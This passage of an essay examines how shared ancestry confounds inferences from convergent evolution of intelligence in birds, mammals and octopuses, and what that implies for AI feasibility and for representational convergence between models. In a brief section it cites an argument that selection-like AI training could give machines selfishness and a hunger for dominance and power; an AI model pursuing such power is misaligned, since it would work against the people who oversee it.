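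Felsenstein's worst case has 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives. Two traits are unrelated within each group, but one group has higher averages for both, so a line fitted to a plot of all 40 species looks significant. The groups may differ only because their two ancestors did. Felsenstein calculated that such a plot contains "more nearly 3 than 40" independent points. Choosing species at random does not help, because 50 species drawn from two groups of nearly identical species still descend from only two ancestors.

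He noted that the problem disappears when traits respond almost immediately to current conditions and keep no trace of ancestry. Intelligence is unlikely to be such a trait, since neuron counts by Kverková, Němec and their colleagues suggest that most amniotes have largely kept their inherited relation between brain size and neuron number.

Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn showed in 2015 that a similar error affects traits that are either present or absent. All mammals have fur and three small bones in the middle ear, and no other living animals have both. A common statistical test treats the many mammal species as repeated evidence that the two traits influence each other, though each may have evolved only once. *Evolutionary sample size and consilience in phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2021) describes the same false result for hair and mammary glands.

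Maddison and FitzJohn also described an "unreplicated burst", in which one trait arises once and a second trait then changes repeatedly within the group that has the first. This is closer to the case of crows and apes. Boyko and Beaulieu (2022) simulated 100 such bursts in *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*. The standard comparison gave an average of 99.96 per cent of its support to the model in which the traits depend on each other, although a single early event could explain the pattern.

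Among land vertebrates, the amniote forebrain arose once, and complex cognition appeared several times in animals that had it. This pattern does not show that the forebrain makes complex cognition likely, because any other feature that the amniote ancestor acquired at about the same time, such as a way of reproducing on dry land, would fit the pattern equally well.

Boyko and Beaulieu think better models can largely solve the statistical problem. The standard test assumes that a trait changes at a constant rate unless the other trait affects it. When they let rates vary across the family tree for reasons unrelated to the other trait, support for false links fell sharply. Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, likewise recommend comparing any proposed cause with a model in which one unusual event changed a whole group. They add that shared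 ancestry does not by itself invalidate a comparison. Ordinary regression requires independent errors (the variation the model doesn't explain), and data from related species can sometimes meet that condition.

These methods can correct for ancestry only when the possible cause varies between lineages. The attractor inference concerns the effect of the starting point, which was the same for birds and mammals.

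### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose there are three hypotheses about how often complex cognition evolves:

| Hypothesis | Chance from an amniote start | Chance from any other start |
|---|---|---|
| Global attractor | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Local attractor | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Contingency | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to what actually happened. If the bird and mammal outcomes are independent once a hypothesis is fixed, the chance that both lineages succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 under either attractor and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 under contingency. Bayes' rule turns these figures into a change of opinion:

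new odds = old odds × ratio of the likelihoods

The two successes therefore favour each attractor over contingency by 64 to 1. They don't favour either attractor over the other, because both give them a probability of 0.64. Someone who began by thinking the three hypotheses equally probable would now give each attractor almost 50 per cent and contingency less than 1 per cent. More amniote successes would make contingency even less probable but leave the two attractors equally probable.

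One success from a distant starting point would distinguish the two hypotheses much better. Its probability is 0.8 under the global attractor hypothesis and 0.05 under the local one, a ratio of 16 to 1. That ratio depends heavily on how unlikely such a success is under the local hypothesis. If the probability were 0.4 instead of 0.05, the ratio would fall to 2 to 1.

### The lineage that asks the question

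Humans are mammals, and no one could ask how often intelligence evolves unless some lineage had evolved it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) analyse this observation selection effect in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. They point out that even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, every civilisation would still find that evolution had produced its own ancestors.

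On this reasoning, the success of the mammalian line was certain to appear in our evidence, so it should not count. The success of the bird line was not certain to appear, because humans could have existed without clever crows. That leaves only the bird line's likelihoods, 0.8 against 0.1, and the ratio falls from 64:1 to 8:1.

Philosophers disagree about whether to make this correction. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

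Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the set of observers. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms. After tails, only one person in a hundred is, so learning that you are in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times more probable. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails 100 times more probable before you learn your room number, which cancels the later evidence for heads.

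The mammals are left out of the count under the Self-Sampling Assumption if the set of observers consists of beings intelligent enough to ask the question. They count again under the Self-Indication Assumption, which weights each hypothesis in proportion to how many observers in our position it predicts. Mammalian observers who share their planet with clever birds would be 64 times as common under either attractor as under contingency.

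Few people would accept the second assumption just to keep the larger figure. Shulman and Bostrom explain that it makes an extremely rare origin of intelligence almost impossible to believe, even if biologists found overwhelming evidence for one. Many philosophers think that an observer's existence alone should not settle so much. Neither assumption helps decide between the local and global attractors, since both attractors give amniotes the same chances.

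Selection effects can also hide luck in the common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, just as the ancestor of animals with eyes already had opsins and *Pax6*, the ancestor of several intelligent lineages might have had some obscure feature that was essential to their later intelligence and very unlikely to evolve. Slides by Shulman list this as one of three explanations for why several animals became intelligent. The ancestral brain may have been unusually easy to extend, and observers would then find themselves descended from it because other brains rarely lead to observers.

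Suppose the amniote ancestor acquired, by a one-in-ten accident, a feature that gave each descendant lineage a 0.8 chance of complex cognition, and that the chance would otherwise have been zero. Two successes then have a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064, well above the 0.01 for ordinary contingency in the worked example. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the success of our own line already implies that the accident happened. The bird lineage's success then has a probability of 0.8, the same as under either attractor, so it provides no evidence against a lucky ancestor.

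### The lineages that did not evolve it

The example so far includes only successes. Lizards and snakes, turtles, and crocodilians also descend from the amniote ancestor, and as far as anyone knows none of them evolved the cognition of a crow or an ape. If each group counts as one failure, the probability of each failure is 0.2 under the attractor hypotheses and 0.9 under contingency. Three failures therefore favour contingency by 4.5 × 4.5 × 4.5, or about 91 to 1. Combined with the 8 to 1 against contingency from birds, the evidence favours contingency by about 11 to 1.

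A weaker attractor does better. The table shows how the comparison changes with the assumed numbers.

| Chance from an amniote start: attractor, contingency | Birds and mammals | Birds only | Birds and three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1 | 64 to 1 for the attractor | 8 to 1 for the attractor | 11 to 1 for contingency |
| 0.8, 0.3 | 7 to 1 for the attractor | 2.7 to 1 for the attractor | 16 to 1 for contingency |
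| 0.4, 0.1 | 16 to 1 for the attractor | 4 to 1 for the attractor | 1.2 to 1 for the attractor |
| 0.4, 0.02 | 400 to 1 for the attractor | 20 to 1 for the attractor | 4.6 to 1 for the attractor |

With one success and three failures, the best-fitting chance of success is 0.25, but it makes that record only about 1.4 times as likely as a chance of 0.1 does. So with the failures included, the amniote record gives little reason to prefer a moderate tendency to a weak one, though it counts strongly against a chance as high as 0.8.

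The number of failures depends partly on how finely a biologist divides the amniotes. Counting each of the thousands of species of finch, pigeon, mouse and lizard as a separate failure would repeat the mistake that Felsenstein described. Finer division also adds successes, such as parrots and elephants. If a biologist recognised 20 lineages besides our own and found complex cognition in four of them, the best-fitting chance would be 0.2. A chance of 0.2 would make that result about 2.4 times as likely as a chance of 0.1 would, which is still weak evidence.

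A defender of the attractor can object that many of these lineages never had much use for intelligence. Brains consume energy and take time to grow. Shulman and Bostrom add that learning is less worthwhile for animals that live in deadly surroundings and die young. A snake that eats once a month may be better off with a small brain. On this view, the relevant probability is the chance that complex cognition evolves where selection favours it, and a lineage without that selection does not count as a failure.

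This is a reasonable objection, but it requires a way to identify the selection pressure without relying on whether intelligence evolved. Otherwise a defender could explain away every unintelligent lineage by saying that intelligence would not have been an advantage.

### What parallel cases still show

Parallel cases are still informative because they show that selection can favour the same outcome repeatedly once the machinery exists. Observer selection does not apply to the bird line after it split from ours, so if the changes between an early amniote and a crow had needed a one-in-a-million accident, clever birds would very probably not exist. Even with the three failures counted, the evidence favours a one-in-four chance over a one-in-a-million chance by about 100,000 to 1.

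Shulman and Bostrom use repeated evolution to rule out extreme difficulty at particular steps. Birds and mammals provide such evidence only for the steps that each lineage took after the split. Their evolution shows that an early amniote's descendants could reach crow-like cognition without extraordinary luck, but not how much luck it took to produce the early amniote.

The two lineages also don't show how hard it is to get from a crow's or a chimpanzee's abilities to a human's. That has happened once, in our own lineage, and we would observe that success however hard the step was. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from doing so by taking over the niche and driving other species extinct. The absence of a second such species is therefore only weak evidence that the last stage is hard.

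Timing provides some evidence about that stage. Shulman and Bostrom call a step "hard" if it would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. On the rare planets where several such steps all happen in time, they tend to be spread fairly evenly through the planet's history, however much they differ in difficulty. Several are therefore unlikely to have happened in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. They infer that at most one hard step occurred in that period, assuming that the steps happen in sequence and that each has a constant chance of occurring.

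### The octopus as a distant case

Telling a local attractor from a global one requires an animal that evolved from a different starting point. Maria Tosches said there are "limited degrees of freedom" in building an intelligent brain, "at least within vertebrates". Outside vertebrates, she told Quanta Magazine, "It's a wild west", and octopuses evolved intelligence completely independently. Bradley Colquitt suggested in the same article that working out how octopuses did so could reveal constraints that apply to all animals.

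The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses are cephalopods, a group of molluscs that also includes squid and cuttlefish. The closest relatives of cephalopods include snails and clams.

Octopuses can learn to solve mechanical problems. *Pull or Push?* (2016) tested whether they could get an L-shaped food container through a tight hole in a partition, which required them to pull it and also push or release it. They succeeded, and adjusted when the experimenters changed the container's starting position. In 2009 Julian Finn, Tom Tregenza and Mark Norman reported that veined octopuses in Indonesia carry halves of coconut shells across the sea floor and later shelter under them. Some biologists regard this as tool use because the shells are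 awkward to carry and useless during the trip.

Cuttlefish have performed well in a test of self-control. Alexandra Schnell and her colleagues reported in 2021 that six cuttlefish ignored food they could eat at once and waited for a live shrimp they preferred, in some cases for about two minutes. Other researchers have used similar tests on apes and crows.

This evidence is thinner than the evidence for corvids. *Pull or Push?* notes that experimental data on octopus cognition are scarce, and *On the importance of integrating comparative anatomy and One Health perspectives* describes octopuses as slow learners, though they can learn to navigate a maze or unscrew a jar. Octopuses could solve puzzles through practice and carry shelters by learning from reward and using inherited habits, without planning as apes may.

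An octopus has around 500 million neurons, some ten thousand times as many as most other molluscs, according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*. Relative to body weight, its nervous system is larger than those of fish and reptiles but smaller than those of birds and mammals. Most of the neurons are in the arms, which can carry out parts of a movement without detailed instructions from the brain. The brain forms a ring around the gullet and has no pallium or thalamus. Its vertical lobe, an important centre for learning and memory, looks nothing like a hippocampus or a neocortex.

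Cephalopods also seem to have evolved large brains under different conditions from apes and crows. Most live alone, die after breeding once and never meet their parents, so group life is unlikely to explain their large brains. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) compared 79 species in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*. Species living in shallow water or on the sea floor had larger brains, while measures of social life showed no relation to brain size. This fits the idea that large brains are an advantage where food is plentiful but takes skill to get. Basava and colleagues caution that the correlations do not establish a cause.

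Octopuses still share a good deal with vertebrates in their genes and cells. Both inherited neurons, opsins and *Pax6*, and both use glutamate, GABA and dopamine to pass signals. In 2022 Ruth Styfhals, Eve Seuntjens and their colleagues sequenced individual cells from the brains of young octopuses. They found that glia, the cells that support neurons, shared a pattern of gene activity with the glia of mice and flies. Neurons in the vertical lobe resembled neurons that flies use for learning.

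Protocadherins are proteins on the surface of neurons that help them form the right connections. In 2015 Caroline Albertin and her colleagues found 168 protocadherin genes in an octopus, more than twice as many as in mammals. Most other invertebrates have few, so cephalopods and vertebrates probably inherited the same old family of genes and expanded it independently.

### Is octopus cognition the same trait?

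The ratio of 16 to 1 applies only if the octopus has the same trait as crows and apes. Barton and Barrett doubt that comparisons between such different animals are fair. They observe that researchers call crows "feathered apes" but never ask whether humans are "wingless crows" or "bony octopuses". Because researchers start with human abilities and look for them in other animals, they may mistake a superficial similarity for the same trait and miss what is unique to the octopus.

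Uncertainty about whether an animal has complex cognition quickly weakens the evidence. Suppose an animal with complex cognition would certainly behave as octopuses do, and an animal without it would have a 50 per cent chance of doing so. The probability of the behaviour is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 under the global attractor hypothesis and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525 under the local one. The ratio falls from 16 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. If only one in twenty animals without complex cognition would behave this way, the ratio is about 8 to 1. Experimental results that simpler kinds of learning could not explain would therefore support the global hypothesis more than further examples of octopuses opening jars.

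Distantly related lineages that did not evolve complex cognition are also evidence. On any usual definition, these include snails, clams, earthworms and starfish. Each such failure has a probability of 0.2 under the global attractor and 0.95 under the local one, so it favours the local attractor by 4.75 to 1. Two failures therefore outweigh the evidence for the global attractor from the octopus, even if its complex cognition is undisputed.

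Supporters of the global attractor may say that a clam has no realistic route to intelligence because it has no head and hardly moves. They are probably right, but a claim limited to active animals with good eyes and many neurons is no longer a claim about almost every starting point. It describes a local attractor that extends well beyond amniotes, and the octopus is much better evidence for that than for a global attractor.

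### Did worms, insects and vertebrates inherit a brain?

Some neuroscientists think the distant ancestor of octopuses and amniotes already had brain centres that many of its descendants kept. If so, the octopus lineage initially had more in common with the amniotes than octopus anatomy suggests.

In 2010 Raju Tomer, Detlev Arendt and their colleagues studied larvae of the ragworm *Platynereis*, a marine relative of earthworms. They aligned images from many larvae to find which genes were active in the same cells. They concentrated on the mushroom bodies, paired brain centres that in insects process smells and store memories. The combination of genes active in the worm's developing mushroom bodies was much like the one in the developing vertebrate pallium. The researchers concluded that both structures descend from one centre in the common ancestor of worms and vertebrates.

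Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth made a similar argument in 2013 about the basal ganglia and the central complex, a part of the insect brain that helps to select and guide movements. They found similarities in the genes that build the two structures, in the arrangement of their circuits and in their use of GABA and dopamine. Disrupting either one also impairs movement. They proposed that both evolved from a circuit that the common ancestor used to choose between actions.

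Critics reply that the genes may be much older than the structures. Acorn worms are more closely related to vertebrates than insects are. In 2003 Christopher Lowe and his colleagues found that many genes that divide up the vertebrate brain are active in the same front-to-back order in an acorn worm, although much of its nervous system is a diffuse net in the skin. An ancestor could therefore have used these genes to lay out its body without having a pallium or basal ganglia. Similar circuits might then have evolved separately, since any animal that can make several movements needs a way to choose between them.

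In 2018 José María Martín-Durán, Andreas Hejnol and their colleagues questioned the related claim that insects and vertebrates inherited a central nerve cord from their common ancestor. They examined several less familiar groups of animals and found that the gene pattern supposedly marking the inherited cord was often missing. They concluded that nerve cords probably evolved more than once. This makes an elaborate brain in the common ancestor harder to accept, though it does not directly refute the claim about the pallium.

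Supporters can answer that acorn worms and other simple animals may have lost a brain that their ancestors had. Parasites and animals that stay in one place have often lost complex organs. Tomer and colleagues also matched combinations of genes within small groups of cells, which is more specific evidence than a row of genes along the body. Even so, the pallium and the mushroom bodies could have evolved separately in lineages that inherited the same programme for making certain neurons, and deep homology at the level of that programme seems the safer conclusion.

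The question is even less settled for cephalopods. In *Cephalopod Brains*, Shigeno, Andrews and colleagues (2018) used gene activity in early embryos and the paths of nerve fibres to look for counterparts of vertebrate brain regions. They describe several similarities but consider it an open question how far any of the regions are really equivalent.

The answer affects how much evidence the octopus provides. If its ancestors did inherit a centre for combining information and a circuit for choosing actions, octopuses' chance of success under the local hypothesis might be 0.3 instead of 0.05, and a definite success would favour the global attractor by only 2.7 to 1. If the critics are right, the octopus is a much more distant case, but its lineage still started with neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom count among the features that evolved only once. Some biologists think comb jellies, which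 resemble jellyfish, evolved neurons separately, but no comb jelly is known to solve the kinds of problems that crows and octopuses solve.

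## What shared ancestry does to inferences about AI

As early as 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that intelligent animals are evidence that people can build intelligent machines. In a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote, he compares intelligence with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. He thought the existence of several intelligent animals "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order".

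Moravec's claim is about feasibility, but other authors have drawn stronger conclusions from repeated evolution. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021), which considers how to evolve intelligence inside a computer, describes highly convergent traits as "robust to initial conditions and external perturbations". It cites the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who holds that human-like intelligence was a probable result of evolution. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes a claim about similarity rather than inevitability. It proposes giving artificial agents the problems that animals face, so that the agents "converge to similar cognitive abilities as the ones found in nature".

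Each inference needs birds and mammals to have differed in something, but not in the same thing.

| Inference | Claim about AI | What must have differed between birds and mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | A system can have complex cognition without a neocortex | The architecture of their brains |
| Inevitability | Strong optimisation will produce general intelligence | Their starting points |
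| Similarity | The resulting minds will share particular features | Anything that could have supplied those features ready-made |

### Feasibility

Corvids have no neocortex, so Güntürkün and colleagues conclude that it is "not a necessity for complex cognition". Common ancestry hardly affects this conclusion, because the brains of crows and apes are built differently whatever their ancestor passed on. The conclusion would be narrower if Karten were right that the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) contains the neocortex's circuit in another arrangement. Crows would then show that complex cognition does not require the neocortex's six layers, but not that it is possible without the circuit.

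Crows are weaker evidence that a machine could match a human. Shulman and Bostrom warn that an animal's abilities may depend on methods that are hard to extend. Chess programs beat people at chess, for example, but engineers can't easily adapt them to other tasks.

Large language models, AI systems trained to predict text, now provide more direct evidence than crows do. They can write working computer programs and solve mathematical problems without a neocortex or any neurons. Researchers disagree about how general these abilities are, but the abilities make the argument from crows almost unnecessary.

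### Inevitability

The claim that strong optimisation will produce general intelligence requires evidence that the starting point matters little. Birds and mammals cannot provide that evidence, because both descend from an early amniote. They support only the narrower claim that an animal with a brain like that ancestor's has a fair chance of leaving some intelligent descendants.

*The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* gives a reason for caution about earlier evolutionary steps, citing Nick Lane's argument that complex cells arose from an extremely unlikely merger of simpler ones. It also suggests that such judgements can help decide at what point in the history of life a digital evolution should begin. An engineer could then build in the improbable steps and leave the computer only the likely ones.

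In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman uses a similar point to defend the inference to AI. Luck early in evolution matters less for engineers, who already have computers and don't need to invent multicellular life. Shulman and Bostrom add that if most of the innovations relevant to AI came after the first nervous systems, then "the evidence from convergent evolution remains quite significant".

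This defence works for steps such as multicellularity. It is weaker if the lucky step was the evolution of an ancestral brain that was easy to extend, because engineers would then have to find an equivalent. They may have found one, since large language models have improved greatly as developers have made them bigger. But that evidence comes from building the models and is independent of the evidence from crows.

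Natural selection and AI training also optimise differently. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2012 that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution within a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, when the fastest computer could perform about 10¹⁶. Developers instead built today's systems using gradient descent, which calculates how each connection in a network contributes to an error and adjusts all the connections slightly to reduce it, whereas evolution depends on random mutations.

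Developers also select for problem-solving deliberately, whereas natural selection favors it only where it helps organisms reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of the selection in evolution acts on other traits, such as those involved in contests between immune systems and parasites. This difference may be the best argument that AI training will produce general intelligence, and it doesn't depend on how often intelligence evolved. It also means that the fact that lizards and turtles stayed small-brained is poor evidence of what deliberate training would do.

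### Similarity

Zaremba suggested to Quanta Magazine that comparing very different brains could eventually reveal features that various intelligences share. Birds and mammals are a doubtful pair to compare for this purpose. *Avian pallial circuits and cognition* (2021) concludes that both groups separately evolved structures that "generate executive processes by similar neurobiological means". Executive processes control other thinking, such as by holding a goal in mind or suppressing an impulse. The means are similar partly because both groups inherited the same kinds of inhibitory neuron and the same dopamine system.

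An artificial network inherited none of this, so it may do the same jobs in another way. Most language models are transformers, networks that process text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and use information from earlier tokens when processing each new one. A transformer can store its intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuse them, whereas a crow or a monkey needs a group of neurons to keep a memory active. A transformer also has no built-in counterpart of the prefrontal cortex. It is a stack of similar layers, though training may give some of them more specialised roles.

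Many artificial agents learn from prediction errors much as animals do, but this similarity did not arise entirely independently. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto drew on psychologists' models of animal learning when they developed such methods in the 1980s.

Shared ancestry can explain similar behaviour. Güntürkün and colleagues argue that birds and mammals use similar mental procedures, and note that pigeons, like monkeys, find it harder to tell two quantities apart when they are close together. But crows and apes probably inherited a simple form of that ability from a common ancestor. There is no reason to expect the same errors from a computer that counts exactly.

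Shared ancestry especially weakens inferences about the goals an AI would have. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* argues that love, friendship and grief evolved independently in elephants, dolphins, whales and humans. These are all mammals, and their ancestors already nursed dependent young and had hormones and brain circuits that bonded mothers to them. Birds are more distantly related, but their social behaviour is also influenced by hormones descended from the same ancestral hormone as mammalian oxytocin. An artificial network has no young to raise and no such hormones, so the repeated evolution of attachment in these animals is little reason to expect it in a machine.

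*The Selfish Machine* argues that alien life would almost certainly trace back to natural selection, and so might share human vices such as "selfishness, competitiveness, a hunger for dominance and power". Shared ancestry does not weaken this argument, which depends on selection rather than on particular neurons or bodies. The argument applies to AI only as far as training resembles natural selection. Ordinary training resembles it loosely, since it adjusts one network to reduce its errors. The resemblance would be closer if many AI systems competed and those that spread most were the ones that lasted.

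### Artificial networks as a distant starting point

Defenders of the inevitability and similarity claims can reasonably reply that artificial networks did not descend from an early amniote, so they provide a test of those claims from a distant starting point. If separately built networks keep developing the same internal features, optimisation may tend to find those features.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. When a network processes a picture, the activity of its units forms a list of numbers, which is the network's representation of the picture. Pictures that the network treats as alike have similar lists. The paper reports that as vision and language models grow, the distances between inputs in one model's representations increasingly match those in another's. The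 hypothesis is named after Plato, who held that an ideal reality lies behind appearances.

Two models are hard to compare because they usually have different numbers of units, and no unit in one corresponds to a particular unit in the other. Researchers therefore compare how each model relates inputs to one another. They might show 1,024 pictures to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model, then check whether pictures that are close together in the first model have captions that are close together in the second.

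The mutual nearest-neighbour score, mKNN, does this directly. For each input, researchers find the *k* nearest other inputs in each model and count how many appear in both lists:

mKNN = average over all inputs of (number of shared neighbours ÷ *k*)

If *k* is 10 and the two lists share three members, that input contributes 0.3. Unrelated models score *k* ÷ (*n* − 1) by chance, where *n* is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

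Centred kernel alignment, CKA, uses the whole set of inputs at once. Let *X* be a table of one model's activity, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let *Y* be the same for the other model. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² ÷ (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

Here *X*ᵀ*Y* measures how strongly each unit in one model varies with each unit in the other, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score of 1 means the two representations are the same apart from rotation and scale.

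Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA rises with a model's width (its number of units), even when two models have nothing in common. In a limited sample, unrelated units vary together slightly by chance. CKA squares these chance covariances, so they add up instead of cancelling out, and wider models have more pairs of units to contribute them. For pure noise, the score is about *d* ÷ (*n* + *d*), where *d* is the width of both models and *n* is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, models 256 units wide would score about 0.2 and models 4,096 units wide about 0.8. Larger models tend to be wider, so they could seem to converge when they were not.

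Deeper models are more likely to match by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 pairs to compare.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the captions, so that each picture has the wrong one, and repeating the whole analysis many times. They set a threshold *τ* that shuffled data exceed only about 5 per cent of the time, and then rescale:

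calibrated score = (observed score − *τ*) ÷ (1 − *τ*), or 0 if the observed score is below *τ*

For instance, an observed score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, and so does a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20.

With this correction, Gröger and colleagues repeated the earlier comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a pair's CKA score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. Better language models matched vision models more closely on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs are. They call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

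*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) later pointed out that the two measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the results need not mean that local structure converges and global structure does not. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange standards of agreement in a lattice, a partial ordering by strictness, and argue that different standards give different answers about convergence. They also find that a model's training procedure and objective, the quantity that training optimizes, determine which standards independently trained models reliably meet. Similarities between models therefore depend on how the models are trained as well as on the world they learn about.

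### Shared training data as common ancestry

Models can resemble one another because they have something like common ancestors. The 204 pairs came from three families of language models and five families of vision models. One of the language families, OpenLLaMA, is a reproduction of another, LLaMA, with much the same architecture and a training set modeled on LLaMA's. Among the vision models, the CLIP family learned from pictures paired with captions, so language had already shaped how it represents pictures.

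Felsenstein's warning about counting species applies here. Models of different sizes from one family are close relatives, so 204 pairs of them give far fewer than 204 independent comparisons. The shuffling test does not address this, because it shuffles only the inputs and leaves the models just as closely related.

Large language models also learn from overlapping collections of web pages, books and computer code, so a feature they share might reflect the world or only the way people write about it. Human writing transmits habits of reasoning and expressions of desire from amniote brains to machines that have no amniote ancestor. This resembles horizontal transfer in biology, in which genes pass between lineages other than from parent to offspring.

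Language models are also much weaker evidence that intelligence is inevitable than a machine that became intelligent without human data would be. A language model begins training after one amniote lineage has already become intelligent and written down much of what it knows. Its success is consistent with a global attractor, but also with a local attractor whose products can be copied. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules and self-play, without studying human games. Those are narrow skills, and a system that acquired broad problem-solving ability in the same way would be much stronger evidence.

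Architecture can make models alike before they have learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Untrained models scored 0.864 on CKA, a measure of how similar networks' internal representations are, and trained models scored 0.612. The paper's explanation is that the models started out similar because they were all transformers, and training drove them apart. In evolutionary terms, this is divergence from a common ancestor, but a researcher who looked only at the trained models could mistake their remaining similarity for convergence. CKA is sensitive to a model's width, but training doesn't change width, so this flaw alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

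The choice of test inputs can also create agreement between models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation depends on the inputs as well as the model. Almost any two competent vision models will separate dogs from ships, so a test full of contrasts this easy would make most models look alike.

Two models may have similar representations without sharing an understanding of the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose that two models learn from the same photographs, in which wolves nearly always stand in snow. Each might develop a unit that responds to both wolves and snow. We could not tell from their agreement whether the unit represents wolves, snow or either one, and both models could have learned the same mistake from the photographs. The paper suggests that a stronger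 hypothesis would need to account for how a system uses its representations in a task.

### Comparisons with brains

Comparing models with human brains removes some of the common ancestry, because brains are not transformers and were not trained on the models' data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats pictures, text and brain activity as three projections of one reality. It uses the Platonic hypothesis to predict that if larger models, models trained on more tasks and models that handle both pictures and text come closer to that reality, they should also resemble brains more.

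Text does not fit this scheme well, because human brains produced it. A language model that resembles the brain of someone reading a story may do so because it learned from the writing of people with similar brains.

Vision allows a fairer test. Raugel and Szafraniec (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained versions of the vision transformer DINOv3 from scratch and compared them with human brains responding to the same images. They varied model size, amount of training and type of training image (photographs from a human viewpoint, satellite images or biological images). All three factors affected how similar the models' representations were to the brain's overall, how they mapped onto the brain's layout, and the order in which they matched its activity over time. The largest models trained on the most human-centred photographs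 resembled brains most.

Satellite images show the real world as much as holiday photographs do, so if a model needed only to capture reality to resemble a brain, the viewpoint of its training images should have mattered less than it did. Part of the resemblance seems to come from training on images of the kinds of things people see.

These networks nevertheless had no neurons, genes or reward signals from a primate. Any likeness they gained through training is evidence that some features of biological vision can arise from a very different starting point. This is the best support here for the similarity claim, though it provides little evidence about planning or goals. Its strength also depends on how similarity is measured, since Gröger and colleagues cite work in which changing the measure changed which models seemed most like the brain.

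Research on navigation shows how a designer's choices can produce a match between an artificial network and a brain. Grid cells are neurons in a rat's brain that fire at regularly spaced points as the animal moves. In 2018 Andrea Banino, Caswell Barry and their colleagues found similar units in an artificial network they had trained to track its position. But when Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained many such networks in 2022, most learned the task without developing grid-like units. Those units depended on particular choices in the training setup.

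### Varying one cause at a time

Raugel and Szafraniec's method could reduce the problem of common ancestry more generally. Suppose that researchers trained models on three kinds of data, with three objectives and three architectures, in all 27 combinations. They could then compare every pair and fit an equation such as

similarity = *a* + *b* × (same data) + *c* × (same objective) + *d* × (same architecture) + *e* × (ability of the weaker model)

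Each of the first three brackets is 1 if the two models share that feature and 0 otherwise. *a* is the baseline for models that share none of the three features. *e* measures whether models become more alike as they become more able, after accounting for the shared features. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that *e* will be clearly above zero. If shared ancestry explains the trend, *e* should be close to zero and most of the similarity should come from *b*, *c* and *d*.

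A real analysis would need more terms, because Raugel and Szafraniec found that their factors interact. It would also need datasets from independent sources, which two samples of the same web pages are not. Satellite images, instrument readings and simulated worlds would be better, and the test inputs should not come from any of the training sets. Raugel and Szafraniec varied the data and the size of the model but used one type of architecture and one general training method, so the effects of architecture and training method still have to be separated.

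A stricter comparison would also test whether the models can use each other's representations. In model stitching, researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple connecting layer, and test how well the combined network performs. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes this as a rigorous test of whether two representations are interchangeable. It also notes that researchers have hardly explored convergence in models that predict the results of actions. We would learn more about planning from such models than from models that match pictures with captions.

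### What the confound leaves open

In the likelihood example, the evidence from birds and mammals was equally probable under the global and local hypotheses, so it doesn't favor either one. Someone who thought a global attractor twice as probable as a local one before learning that crows are clever should still think so afterward.

Artificial minds could resemble ours even without shared ancestry. Crows and monkeys may share a limit on working memory because of neurons they inherited, but a machine could develop a similar limit for a different reason. Neurons in fruit flies and monkeys divide their response by the total input, and transformers do something comparable when they divide their attention among earlier tokens. Any system that divides a limited quantity among several items may need this kind of calculation. Researchers can examine trained systems to find out which other features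 recur, whether or not crows and apes have them.
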